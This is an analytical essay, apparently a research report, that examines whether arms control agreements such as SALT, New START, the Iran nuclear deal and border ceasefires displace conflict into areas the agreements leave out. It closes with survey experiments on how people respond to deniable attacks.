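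By December 1979 Brezhnev had much less to lose by invading Afghanistan. The SALT II treaty was stuck in the US Senate, and NATO was about to approve new American missiles in Europe. It approved them on 12 December, the same day that a small group of Politburo members decided to intervene. This is what dampening predicts, since restraint weakened as the expected gains from arms control disappeared. But Hafizullah Amin had also overthrown and killed the Afghan leader whom Moscow preferred, and Soviet officials feared that he would turn to the United States. Amin's takeover might have led to an invasion even if the Senate had approved SALT II in the autumn.

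The United States had also started aiding the Afghan rebels before the invasion. On 3 July 1979, about two weeks after signing SALT II, Carter authorised a small programme of non-lethal aid. After the invasion, the United States supplied the rebels with large quantities of weapons.

Even then, the limits in SALT II mostly held, though the treaty never came into force. Each government said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the other showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union never made the cut in launchers that the treaty required by the end of 1981, and the United States accused it of other violations, but neither side went far over the ceilings. Reagan gave up the policy in May 1986, and that November the United States exceeded one of the limits by putting cruise missiles on one more bomber than the treaty allowed.

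In the same years the Reagan administration increased American support for rebels in Afghanistan, Nicaragua and later Angola. Shielding can't explain this, because Reagan had campaigned against SALT II and would not have held back against Moscow to save it. He kept to its limits because Soviet factories were producing large missiles that could carry more warheads than the treaty allowed, so the Soviet Union might well have gained more than the United States if the limits had ended. This is another case of common cause, since both governments could find the limits useful while disagreeing about almost everything else.

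### The INF Treaty and the end of the war in Afghanistan

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. When it was signed, about 100,000 Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan against guerrillas armed by the CIA. At the same summit Gorbachev offered to withdraw the troops within a year if the United States stopped the arms supplies, but Reagan would not agree.

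The American escalation in Afghanistan and the Soviet decision to leave both came before the INF treaty. The guerrillas first used American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in September 1986, a few weeks before the Reykjavik summit, where the outline of the treaty took shape. Gorbachev had called the war a "bleeding wound" that February, and in November 1986 he told the Politburo that it had to end within a year or two. He wanted the treaty and the withdrawal for similar reasons, to cut military costs and improve relations with the West. A common cause fits here too, though the result was the opposite of the one in 1958. The rivalry was weakening, which led to both the agreement and the reduction in fighting.

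The United States and the Soviet Union kept sending arms to Afghanistan after the Soviet army left. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw under the Geneva Accords of April 1988, and its last troops left in February 1989. The United States insisted that it could go on arming the rebels for as long as the Soviet Union armed the government in Kabul, and both did. They did not agree to stop until September 1991, with the halt taking effect in January 1992. Because the accords covered troops but not weapons, Afghans went on fighting each other with foreign arms for almost three years after the withdrawal. The accords did end the Soviet occupation, however, so they changed more than the way the two superpowers competed there.

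### Weapons outside the limits

Displacement is easiest to find in the weapons themselves. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after the treaty. Burr and Montford conclude that it helped both arsenals to develop by making underground tests routine. The treaty also ended atmospheric testing by the two biggest testers, which greatly benefited people downwind even if it did nothing to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford cite an official American study that tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths.

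SALT I had an equivalent gap because it did not restrict putting multiple warheads on missiles. In April 1970 the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of multiple-warhead missiles, but with on-site inspection, which it knew Moscow disliked. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not tests, which would have let it catch up with American technology. Neither side accepted the other's offer. The United States then replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, increasing the total from 550 warheads to 1,650 without adding silos. The Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the SS-18. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences before the first deployments.

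Domestic bargaining widened both gaps, because institutions that stood to lose from a limit won compensation in areas it did not cover. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had enough influence in the Senate to block the test ban. Burr and Montford note that they approved it only after the White House accepted their conditions on testing, which included a vigorous underground programme. In 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, tied his support for SALT I to money for a new submarine and a new bomber. The Japanese navy had struck a similar bargain over the London treaty of 1930.

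But this compensation went into other weapons. The CIA's Angolan programme cost about $32 million, roughly the price of a few long-range missiles, so money freed by SALT can hardly explain it. No sponsor of a proxy war in this period needed savings from a treaty to pay for it.

### Would the wars have happened anyway?

Vietnam, like Korea, was a large proxy war that began before détente, and the Soviet Union and China were arming North Vietnam long before 1972. Decolonisation also kept creating opportunities for outside powers to intervene. Portugal's empire collapsed because its officers were tired of fighting in Africa, and Angola would have had its civil war in 1975 even if Nixon and Brezhnev had never met. Outsiders determined how long and how destructive that war would be, but they included Cuba, South Africa and Zaire, which had their own reasons to intervene, as well as the superpowers.

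Watts and colleagues find that geopolitical motives matter most when states decide to support armed groups abroad, above all the wish to weaken a rival and shift a regional balance. They also find that the number of civil wars in which a foreign state backed at least one side peaked in the late Cold War and fell substantially over the next twenty years. Foreign involvement was therefore highest after détente had failed, and it fell when arms control was making its deepest cuts. If SALT had caused this involvement, one would expect it to have peaked when détente was strongest and declined as détente broke down. This evidence is only suggestive, because the count includes many wars in which neither superpower had much interest.

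Practice may also help explain the long rise. According to the same study, the Soviet Union took decades to develop its proxy capabilities, and states that had such capabilities tended to use them more widely than they first intended. By the mid-1970s Moscow had the transport aircraft it had lacked during the Congo crisis, and could supply a war in southern Africa. It also had about as many long-range missiles as the United States. This parity may well have emboldened Moscow, but SALT did not create it.

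### Incidents at sea

The superpowers did reduce some dangerous behaviour outside their nuclear arsenals through an agreement that addressed it directly. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other at close range and cut across each other's bows, while aircraft flew low over their decks. Two Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on consecutive days in 1967. At the Moscow summit in May 1972 the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of ships in formation and banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

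American sources usually put the number of serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. Navies decide which incidents to report, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Relations were improving in those years, which must have contributed to the fall. But the annual meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts had lapsed, and officers on both sides thought the agreement worked.

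The Incidents at Sea Agreement had several advantages over the Basic Principles. It listed specific manoeuvres, and crews could see whether the other side was complying. Both navies had crews at risk, and neither had to give up a political aim, since a Soviet captain could follow the rules and still shadow an American carrier.

The agreement set no minimum distance between ships, and it did not apply to submerged submarines because neither navy wanted to reveal where its submarines were. American and Soviet submarines continued to trail each other, and in November 1974 an American missile submarine collided with a Soviet submarine shortly after leaving its base in Scotland. Both governments kept the collision secret.

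## Border accords, ceasefires, cyber pledges and nuclear deals since 1990

Most government files on agreements made since the Cold War are still closed, so the evidence is largely public statements and counts of incidents. The counts vary widely in quality, and several come from one of the rivals.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left out | Who counts the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–China border accord, 1996 | Gunfire and explosions near the disputed line | Road-building and most patrols | The Indian government and the press, for Chinese crossings only |
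| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Enriched uranium and centrifuges | Missiles and armed groups abroad | Nobody counts them all; the U.S. military counts attacks on its own forces |
| U.S.–China cyber pledge, 2015 | Theft of trade secrets to benefit companies | Spying for national security | Security companies, mainly on their customers' networks |
| Minsk agreements, 2014–15 | Shooting at the front and heavy weapons near it | Cyberattacks, the sea and Crimea | International monitors, for the front only |
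| New START, 2011–2026 | Deployed long-range nuclear warheads and their launchers | Shorter-range nuclear weapons, conventional war and sabotage | Journalists and research institutes |
| India–Pakistan ceasefire, renewed 2021 | Firing across the line in Kashmir | Militant attacks elsewhere | Each army, for the other's firing; research groups, for deaths |

### Galwan, a battle without guns

On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, in the Himalayan region of Ladakh. Chadha (2024), in *Negotiating the India-China Standoff*, reports that twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died, the first deaths on the border since 1975. According to Liu, writing in the South China Morning Post, the soldiers used fists, sticks and rocks because of a 1996 agreement between their governments. The agreement bans gunfire and explosions within two kilometres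 of the Line of Actual Control, the unmarked line between the two armies.

The 1996 agreement also forbids either side to use its military capability against the other, according to the Indian news site Firstpost. A 2005 protocol, reprinted in Outlook India's *Confidence Building Measures*, bans force and threats of force whenever patrols come face to face. The soldiers who fought therefore broke a general promise not to use force but kept a specific one not to fire guns. The specific promise was probably easier to keep because a gunshot is easy to recognize, while pushing and shoving can gradually turn into a deadly fight.

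The ban on gunfire may have made soldiers slightly more willing to stand within arm's reach of each other, since they expected no shooting. It probably also saved lives. In 1967 Indian and Chinese troops fought with machine guns and artillery at two passes in Sikkim, and India alone lost more than 80 soldiers. But the border had already gone 21 years without a fatal clash when the two governments signed the 1996 accord, so the accord was not the only reason for the quiet that followed.

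Counts of border crossings start too late to compare the years before and after 1996. *Rising tension in the Himalayas* (Brethouwer, Fokkink and colleagues, 2022) gives Indian government figures for Chinese "incursions". These figures begin in 2006 and average 334 a year, with 140 incursions in 2007, 426 in 2012 and 663 in 2019. The paper's own dataset, built from press reports that several outlets had confirmed, has only eight a year.

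Both series rise over the period but can differ widely in a single year. The press dataset contains only three incidents for 2019, the year the Indian government recorded its highest total. Brethouwer and colleagues attribute this to both governments playing down the tension while their leaders held friendly summits. The official count includes trivial evidence, such as food cans that Chinese patrols left behind. Neither series covers Indian crossings.

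*China's Coercive Tactics on the Line of Actual Control* (Sehgal and Maan, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to roads. China built them first and moved troops forward, India followed, and patrols from both sides met more often. Sehgal and Maan admit that Indian patrolling also increased, and this is more credible because they write for an Indian army think tank and blame China for starting every standoff. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Conflict on Sino Indian Border* (2020) also identifies Chinese opposition to Indian construction as the apparent cause of the first scuffle in May 2020. Both sides would have wanted better roads without a ban on firearms, so common cause fits Galwan better than displacement.

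The press data also allow a rough test of displacement along the border. If pressure blocked in one sector moved to another, incursions in the west should tend to rise when those in the east fell. Brethouwer and colleagues find that incursions in the two sectors are statistically independent, although major incidents raise tension along the whole border for years. The data cover only about 120 incidents over fifteen years, so the test could easily miss a modest shift.

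The Galwan fight weakened the limit on firearms. Within a week, according to Rediff's *Ladakh Clash* (2020), the Indian army had authorised field commanders to allow gunfire in rare cases. In September each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first use of firearms on the border in 45 years, and Rediff's *3 firing incidents between India-China in last 20 days* (2020) reported three such episodes. None of them killed anyone. When the armies clashed at Yangtse in December 2022, they again fought with clubs and fists. By then the standoff had brought more than 100,000 troops to the border, which the firearms ban had not prevented. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on patrolling in the last two disputed areas, and in December India announced that the troops there had disengaged.

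### Iran before and after the American withdrawal

Iran's July 2015 deal with six world powers strictly limited its nuclear program. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026), Iran had to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98% and its operating centrifuges by two-thirds. In return it received sanctions relief worth nearly $100 billion. The deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported abroad, although the United States argued that Iran's missile work violated the UN resolution that accompanied the deal.

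Iran had been supporting Hezbollah in Lebanon since the 1980s. Militias it armed had killed hundreds of American soldiers in Iraq by 2011, and it was fighting for the Syrian government well before the nuclear talks succeeded. All of this activity continued under the deal, and some of it grew. Iran went on testing missiles, and in late 2017 its Houthi allies in Yemen fired missiles at Riyadh that UN investigators traced partly to Iranian designs. Critics of the deal said sanctions relief was paying for these activities. The extra money probably helped, but Iran had made its main commitments in Syria and Yemen while sanctions were in force.

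Direct friction between Iran and the United States showed a different pattern. The U.S. Navy recorded 23 unsafe encounters with Iranian vessels in 2015, 36 in 2016 and 14 in 2017, and reported early in 2018 that they had stopped. Militias allied with Iran also largely left American troops in Iraq alone in these years, but both were fighting the Islamic State there, which would explain the militias' restraint even without a nuclear deal.

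The nuclear deal also gave Iran some protection from sanctions over its missile tests. In January 2016 the Obama administration delayed those sanctions until the deal had taken effect and Iran had released several American prisoners. The delay lasted only about two weeks, and the prisoners were at least as good a reason for it as the deal.

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, partly because it did not cover missiles and proxies. If the deal had been restraining Iran beyond its nuclear programme, attacks should have increased once Iran lost the deal's benefits. They did, but only after a year, during which Iran kept to the nuclear limits while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. In spring 2019 the United States designated Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organisation and ended the last exemptions for countries buying Iranian oil. Attacks on six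 tankers near the Strait of Hormuz followed in May and June. Iran denied responsibility but openly shot down an American drone. In September drones and missiles temporarily halved Saudi oil production. The Houthis claimed the attack, but Washington blamed Iran.

This sequence supports dampening, and the year's delay suggests how it worked. Iran seems to have held back while it hoped to keep some of its oil income and then attacked shipping once it had little left to lose. The timing is better evidence than usual because a change of American president, rather than a crisis in the Gulf, ended the deal.

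But after leaving the deal in 2018, the United States also tried to stop Iran from selling any oil, which might have provoked attacks even if no deal had ever existed. In 2012, when Western governments first imposed severe oil sanctions, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Nobody was attacking tankers that year, so the 2019 response was more dangerous, but the earlier case shows that economic pressure alone could lead to deniable attacks. Ending the deal probably worsened the peripheral conflict mainly because of the accompanying sanctions.

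Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits in July 2019, so after the deal ended it escalated in both domains rather than simply shifting effort between them. In January 2020 an American air strike killed Qasem Soleimani, who ran Iran's network of foreign militias, and Tehran then abandoned its remaining commitments. In the months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iranian-backed forces attacked American and coalition troops in Iraq and Syria more than 170 times. Israel and Iran struck each other's territory directly in 2024. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

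On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran after it refused to give up uranium enrichment entirely. Their stated aims included ending Iran's missile programme and its support for proxies, neither of which the 2015 deal covered. But the dispute that led to war was over enrichment, which the deal had regulated. The collapse of an agreed limit can therefore revive the conflict it had managed. It is uncertain whether the deal would have prevented the war, because Hamas's attack, the fall of the Syrian government and two changes of American president all came between the American withdrawal from the deal and the war.

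An interim agreement in June stopped the large-scale fighting, but both sides kept trading strikes and Iran kept attacking merchant ships. Even in an open war, the number of attacks is uncertain. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that a British naval centre recorded at least 17 attacks on shipping in November 2026, while Iran claimed almost daily that ships had hit mines but rarely offered evidence. Iran had denied attacks that others blamed on it in 2019, but once it wanted to show that it controlled the strait, it had a reason to exaggerate.

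### The pledge on commercial hacking

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The pledge had no inspectors or penalties, and it left both countries free to spy on each other for security purposes. That was a large exception, since hackers working for China had recently stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people from an American government agency.

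The best-known count of intrusions is in *Red Line Drawn*, which the security company FireEye published in June 2016. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It found more than 60 active break-ins in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their pledge, although American officials could present the decline as a success for the pledge.

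In 2013 another security company, Mandiant, publicly traced a long series of thefts to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. Xi was also fighting corruption in the army, where some hackers had been selling their services privately, and preparing to reorganise its cyber forces. FireEye attributed the decline to a combination of domestic reform, public exposure and American pressure. The pledge may have helped keep hacking at the lower level for longer, or it may only have confirmed a change that Xi already wanted.

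FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, mostly on the networks of its customers and of victims who called it in. Its count would have fallen whether hackers stopped or just became more careful. FireEye thought that Chinese operations had become more focused and less conspicuous. CrowdStrike, a rival company, reported Chinese attempts to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical firms in the three weeks after the pledge, the first on the day after the announcement.

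Some Chinese hacking may have shifted to other countries. The Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky told Bloomberg that it had found 194 Chinese attacks on Russian defence, nuclear and aviation targets in the first seven months of 2016, compared with 72 in all of 2015. The increase fits that explanation, but China had long been interested in Russian weapons, and Kaspersky may have been looking harder.

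By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the U.S. National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A trade war had begun that year, so China had less to gain from American goodwill. This fits dampening, but the methods had started to change earlier.

Much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and the private contractors it hired. In December 2018 the United States charged two men who, according to prosecutors, had worked with the ministry through a company in Tianjin. Their group had broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which gave it access to many of those firms' clients. Prosecutors said that campaign began in 2014, so it too predated the pledge.

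Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a contractor in Shanghai, show that police and security offices in many parts of China bought stolen data from it, sometimes after i-Soon had chosen the targets itself. American prosecutors later alleged that it charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Buying from such a firm makes it easier for officials to deny that the government ordered the theft.

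The pledge covers commercial hacking that a government "knowingly" supports as well as hacking it does itself, so a ministry that hires a company to steal trade secrets for Chinese firms is cheating through a proxy. The same company can steal government secrets without breaking the pledge, and an outsider who sees only the intrusion may not be able to tell which kind of theft it is. Violations are therefore even harder to count than intrusions.

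### What the monitors heard in eastern Ukraine

Russian-backed separatists had been fighting the Ukrainian army for five months when negotiators signed the first Minsk agreement in September 2014. It soon broke down. A second agreement, in February 2015, called for another ceasefire and for both sides to pull back heavy weapons to create buffer zones 50 to 140 kilometres wide. Russian and separatist forces ignored this ceasefire for its first few days, until they had captured the railway town of Debaltseve. Russia signed both agreements but insisted it was a mediator and not a party to the war. The agreements did not mention cyberattacks or Crimea, which Russia had annexed.

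The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had hundreds of monitors on both sides of the front. No other agreement in this comparison has such detailed compliance records, but the totals should be interpreted with care.

| Year | Ceasefire violations the OSCE recorded | Civilians killed in the conflict (UN count) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 401,000 | 117 |
| 2018 | about 312,000 | 58 |
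| 2019 | about 300,000 | 27 |
| 2020 | about 135,000 | 26 |
| 2021 | about 94,000 | 25 |

The monitors counted each explosion, burst of fire and single shot, so a shell that killed a family might add only one violation to a night's total of hundreds. Recorded violations fell by more than two-thirds between 2019 and 2021, but civilian deaths fell only slightly. The monitors usually stayed in at night and relied on cameras, so installing more cameras could raise the count. Armed men often blocked their patrols and jammed their drones. The monitors did not say who was responsible for most of the firing, and they could see little of the border across which Russia supplied the separatists.

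The UN's death figures are better evidence of what the Minsk agreements achieved. About 2,000 civilians died in 2014, some 950 in 2015 and 112 in 2016, after large offensives had stopped. Exhaustion and the threat of further sanctions probably also contributed to the decline, and the separatists had just taken the town they most wanted.

Russia attacked Ukraine by other means during these years. Hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 and hit the grid again a year later. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. In November 2018 Russian coastguards seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near Crimea.

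The dates are consistent with displacement, because the most destructive cyberattacks came after the ground war had slowed. But Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's election commission in May 2014, before any ceasefire. Russia's hackers and artillery crews were also different people with separate budgets, so they could easily attack at the same time. They did so in 2017, the year of both NotPetya and the most ceasefire violations in the table.

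Monitors counted less shooting along the line in 2020 and 2021, but their figures did not measure Russian plans and so could not show that an invasion was coming. Just before it began, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* that Russia might turn to open war because it was slowly losing the limited one.

### New START and sabotage in Europe

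New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS. The treaty took effect in February 2011. While it was in force, Russia annexed Crimea, interfered in the 2016 American election and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

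Even so, the numerical limits held fairly well. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. A limit that tight could have led Russia to put more effort into other weapons, most obviously shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. It seems much less likely to have led Russia to pay for arson in London or Vilnius.

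If the treaty contributed to the sabotage, it more likely did so by shielding Russia from punishment, but the American record is mostly evidence against that. In early 2021 Joe Biden extended New START for five years while his intelligence agencies were still investigating SolarWinds, a Russian hacking operation that had reached several government departments. That April he imposed sanctions over the hacking and expelled ten Russian diplomats, while keeping the treaty's limits in place.

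It was Moscow that linked the New START treaty to the war in Ukraine, using inspections as a means of protest. It stopped them in August 2022, five months into the full-scale war. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine to attack bomber bases that the treaty would have opened to American inspectors. He promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, which Russia found the most useful part of the agreement, and in September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

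Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe grew during the same period. Seth Jones, also at CSIS, counted 3 attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. CEPA's *War Without End*, a 2026 report from another Washington research institute, describes arson, damage to undersea cables and attacks on computer networks. Russia often used criminals and other recruits who might not know who was paying them. European governments had expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after the 2022 invasion, which made Russia more dependent on such proxies.

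The counts depend heavily on definitions. CEPA includes both incidents that officials or journalists have confirmed as Russian and others that they consider highly likely to be, and its sources include a tally of airspace violations as well as lists of sabotage. Governments also began to look more carefully for Russian involvement after 2022, so part of the rise could come from better detection. But CEPA finds that European states still treat many attacks as ordinary crimes or shipping accidents, which would keep them out of the totals. Little weight should be put on the exact size of the elevenfold rise, though it is too large to be only a change in reporting.

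The war in Ukraine explains the campaign better than New START does. CEPA finds that the operations have become more closely coordinated with Russian war aims since 2022, and many of the targets were connected with military aid to Kyiv. Russia also had a reason to prefer setting fires and cutting cables to firing missiles, since an open attack on a NATO member could have started a much larger war. In past interventions, it similarly tended to use milder methods against NATO members. CEPA attributes Europe's weak response to slow decisions, demands for courtroom proof and fear of escalation, none of which has much to do with protecting a nuclear treaty.

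The treaty's expiry should help show which explanation is right, because sabotage would fall afterwards if the treaty had a permissive effect and rise if it had a dampening one. But less than a year has passed, the war has continued, and neither nuclear arsenal has changed enough to make Europe feel much more or less safe.

### A quiet line in Kashmir

India and Pakistan first agreed to a ceasefire along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between them, in 2003. By 2020 it had almost collapsed. India accused Pakistan of 5,133 violations that year, and Pakistan accused India of about 3,100. Each army counted only the other's firing, and neither gave outsiders the means to check its count. In February 2021 the two armies unexpectedly promised to observe the ceasefire strictly, and the shelling stopped almost at once. India reported only a handful of violations over the next few years.

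The South Asia Terrorism Portal, an Indian database, records about 320 deaths from militant violence in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2020, 250 in 2022 and fewer than 130 in 2024. If militants had been a substitute for artillery, their attacks should have increased after the ceasefire. Indian officers had long claimed that Pakistani shelling gave cover to militants crossing the Line of Control. If the officers were right, less shelling would mean less infiltration.

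The remaining violence shifted to the hills of Poonch and Rajouri, south of the Kashmir valley. Militants repeatedly ambushed soldiers there from late 2021, after more than a decade with little fighting. The ceasefire probably did not cause this shift, since it covered the Line of Control in both areas. After the Galwan clash, the Indian army had sent some of the troops who patrolled those hills to Ladakh to face China, which gave militants an opening. The standoff with China may also have persuaded India to renew the ceasefire with Pakistan.

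On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in the Kashmir valley. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and firing across the Line of Control resumed two days later. India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May. The two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days, sometimes far from Kashmir, before agreeing to stop.

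The ceasefire had prevented neither the attack nor the war. Nor had it simply moved the violence elsewhere, because fighting broke out along the line too, and shelling there killed many of the civilians who died in May. Pahalgam shows that a single attack outside a limit can undo it, as the U-2 flight damaged the test-ban talks in 1960. It matters a great deal for the theory whether Pakistan's army ordered the attack, tolerated the group behind it or knew nothing. If the army ordered it, Pakistan had continued its campaign by other means; otherwise, the ceasefire failed because of an actor that had never agreed to it.

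### What cases chosen for their violence can show

All six agreements are well known partly because something violent happened alongside them, so they can't be used to estimate how often agreements lead to peripheral conflict. Suppose peripheral conflict rises in 25 of 100 pairs of rivals with an agreement and in 25 of 100 similar pairs without one. The agreements then make no difference, but a researcher who picks six famous cases from the 25 pairs with an agreement and rising conflict will find that conflict rose in all six.

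Lippert (2025) observes in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that successful arms control agreements attract little attention because there is so little to discuss. Few people write about the 1920 treaty that demilitarised Spitsbergen, a Norwegian Arctic archipelago, for example. Lippert tried to study every relevant agreement on conventional forces in Europe since the First World War, about three dozen in all, and found that rivalry between great powers did not consistently lead to failure.

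Even Lippert's broader list does not show whether conflict moves elsewhere, because he generally judges an agreement by whether the main parties later fought over the issues it was meant to address. A treaty could succeed by that standard while both sides armed rebels on another continent.

Governments also often agree to a limit when violence is unusually high, as in Ukraine in February 2015 and Kashmir in 2021. Violence at a peak tends to fall even without an agreement, so a simple before-and-after comparison will overstate how much the agreement reduced violence. The same problem can make an agreement look harmful if governments sign it during an unusually calm period.

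Comparisons within a case avoid some of these problems because their findings don't depend on how the cases were chosen. Chinese hacking had started to fall before the 2015 pledge, and Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before attacks on shipping began. But Iran is the only one of the six cases that supports dampening fairly strongly, and someone looking for dramatic endings would probably have picked it.

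The cases also contradict two general claims. Militant violence in Kashmir fell while the front was quiet, so limiting one kind of violence does not always increase another. Sabotage in Europe grew while New START's limits were still in place, so the risk of losing an agreement does not always restrain a rival. In all six cases, the rivals were already active outside the limit before they agreed to it. Indian and Chinese patrols had confronted each other in the 1980s, Iran had its proxies, China was spying for security purposes, Russia had used hackers and poisoners abroad, and militants had been fighting in Kashmir since 1989. At most, the agreements changed the amount or form of existing conflict.

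## Experiments on how people respond to deniable attacks

The Pahalgam attack led to four days of war between India and Pakistan, while most of the sabotage in Europe has led to little more than arrests and protests. The victim's response largely determines whether a peripheral clash stays peripheral, but real attacks differ in too many ways for researchers to tell what shaped each response. In an experiment, they can describe an attack to participants and randomly vary only who carried it out or how. Large differences in the answers should then come from those details.

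### Cadets and an attack in Somalia

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's military academy. The cadets read that attackers had crossed the Somali border and struck American troops in a coastal city, causing casualties among four soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The scenario had six versions, and about 120 cadets read each one. The attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and they used either an armed attack or a cyberattack.

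Each cadet then chose one American response. The options were to do nothing, issue a public denunciation, or target either the state or the insurgents with an armed operation, a cyber operation or sanctions.

Most earlier research on covert attacks dealt with the victim's uncertainty about who attacked it. Sukin and Hedgecock treat deniability separately, because a state can disown an attack that everyone knows it made. Israel, for example, said nothing for over a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility. Using a proxy makes an attack easier to deny because outsiders can't tell how far the sponsor directed it. Cyberattacks are also easier to deny, because the victim often can't publish its evidence without revealing how it detects intruders.

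Scholars had disagreed about whether deniable attacks provoke escalation. Some expected they would, since hitting a proxy does little harm to its sponsor and so does little to deter it. Others expected restraint, because a victim that punishes a state for an attack the state denies may look like the aggressor. Sukin and Hedgecock expected escalation to be more common but milder. They picture conflict as a ladder with deniable attacks near the bottom, where climbing another rung is easy and still leaves the victim fairly low.

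The researchers classified each response by comparing it with the attack. Answering a cyberattack with an armed one counted as escalation, and so did answering a proxy's attack by targeting its sponsor.

| Attack | Milder response | Matching response | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Armed attack | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| By the Iranian army | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| By insurgents, sponsored or not | 26% | 46% | 28% |

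The pattern fits their prediction, but part of it results from how responses were classified. No response to an armed attack by the Iranian army could count as escalation, because the strongest option available, an armed attack on Iran, would only match it. A cadet who always wanted an armed strike on insurgents would be classified as de-escalating after the Iranian army's attack, matching after an armed attack by insurgents, and escalating after a cyberattack by the same insurgents.

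Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and argue that real escalation ladders also have a top. They also show that the cadets weren't choosing at random. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% escalated, compared with the 43% that random choice would give. After an attack by the same group with ordinary weapons, as in most proxy wars, only 9% escalated, compared with 29% at random. The other 91% chose a matching or milder response. These results don't rule out cadets with a fixed preference, but they do show that the high rate of escalation came mainly from the cyberattacks.

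The finding on intensity is more convincing because it doesn't depend on comparing each response with the attack. When the Iranian army made the attack, 27% of cadets wanted an armed strike on Iran, compared with 7% when Iranian-sponsored insurgents made it. Yet 71% of the cadets in the second group thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. Cyberattacks also made cadets 32 percentage points more likely to choose a cyber response, after adjusting for their backgrounds and views. But cadets didn't reliably respond in kind, since about a third answered a cyberattack with physical force.

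Deniability also did not reduce the cadets' overall demand for a military response, whether armed or cyber. Using a proxy protected Iran fairly well but did not protect the proxy. After the same adjustments, overall demand was about 6 points higher after cyberattacks and 5 points higher after attacks by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, though both differences could easily be due to chance. It was 10 points higher after attacks by insurgents with no named sponsor, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

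The cadets' explanations fit this. Variants of "proportional" appeared 89 times, more often than any other relevant term that Sukin and Hedgecock counted. One cadet favoured striking the Iranian-backed group as a way of "getting the point across in the safest manner".

### Blame, force and slow discoveries

Americans seem to make a similar distinction. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* (Williamson 2024) reports experiments in three surveys about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When the attackers were proxies, respondents blamed the foreign government modestly less and were less keen on sanctions against its senior leaders, but their attitudes to more forceful American responses did not change.

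This is close to the cadets' overall demand for a military response, and it makes the claim that deniability increases escalation seem less certain. Neither study suggests that people want less force when a proxy attacks. The sponsor benefits because people blame it less and, in the study of cadets, were less likely to choose it as the target.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) report results that seem to contradict their later work. They varied whether an attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how long it took to discover and how certain investigators were about who was responsible. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, but it fell when discovery was slow or the attacker was uncertain, for both physical attacks and cyberattacks.

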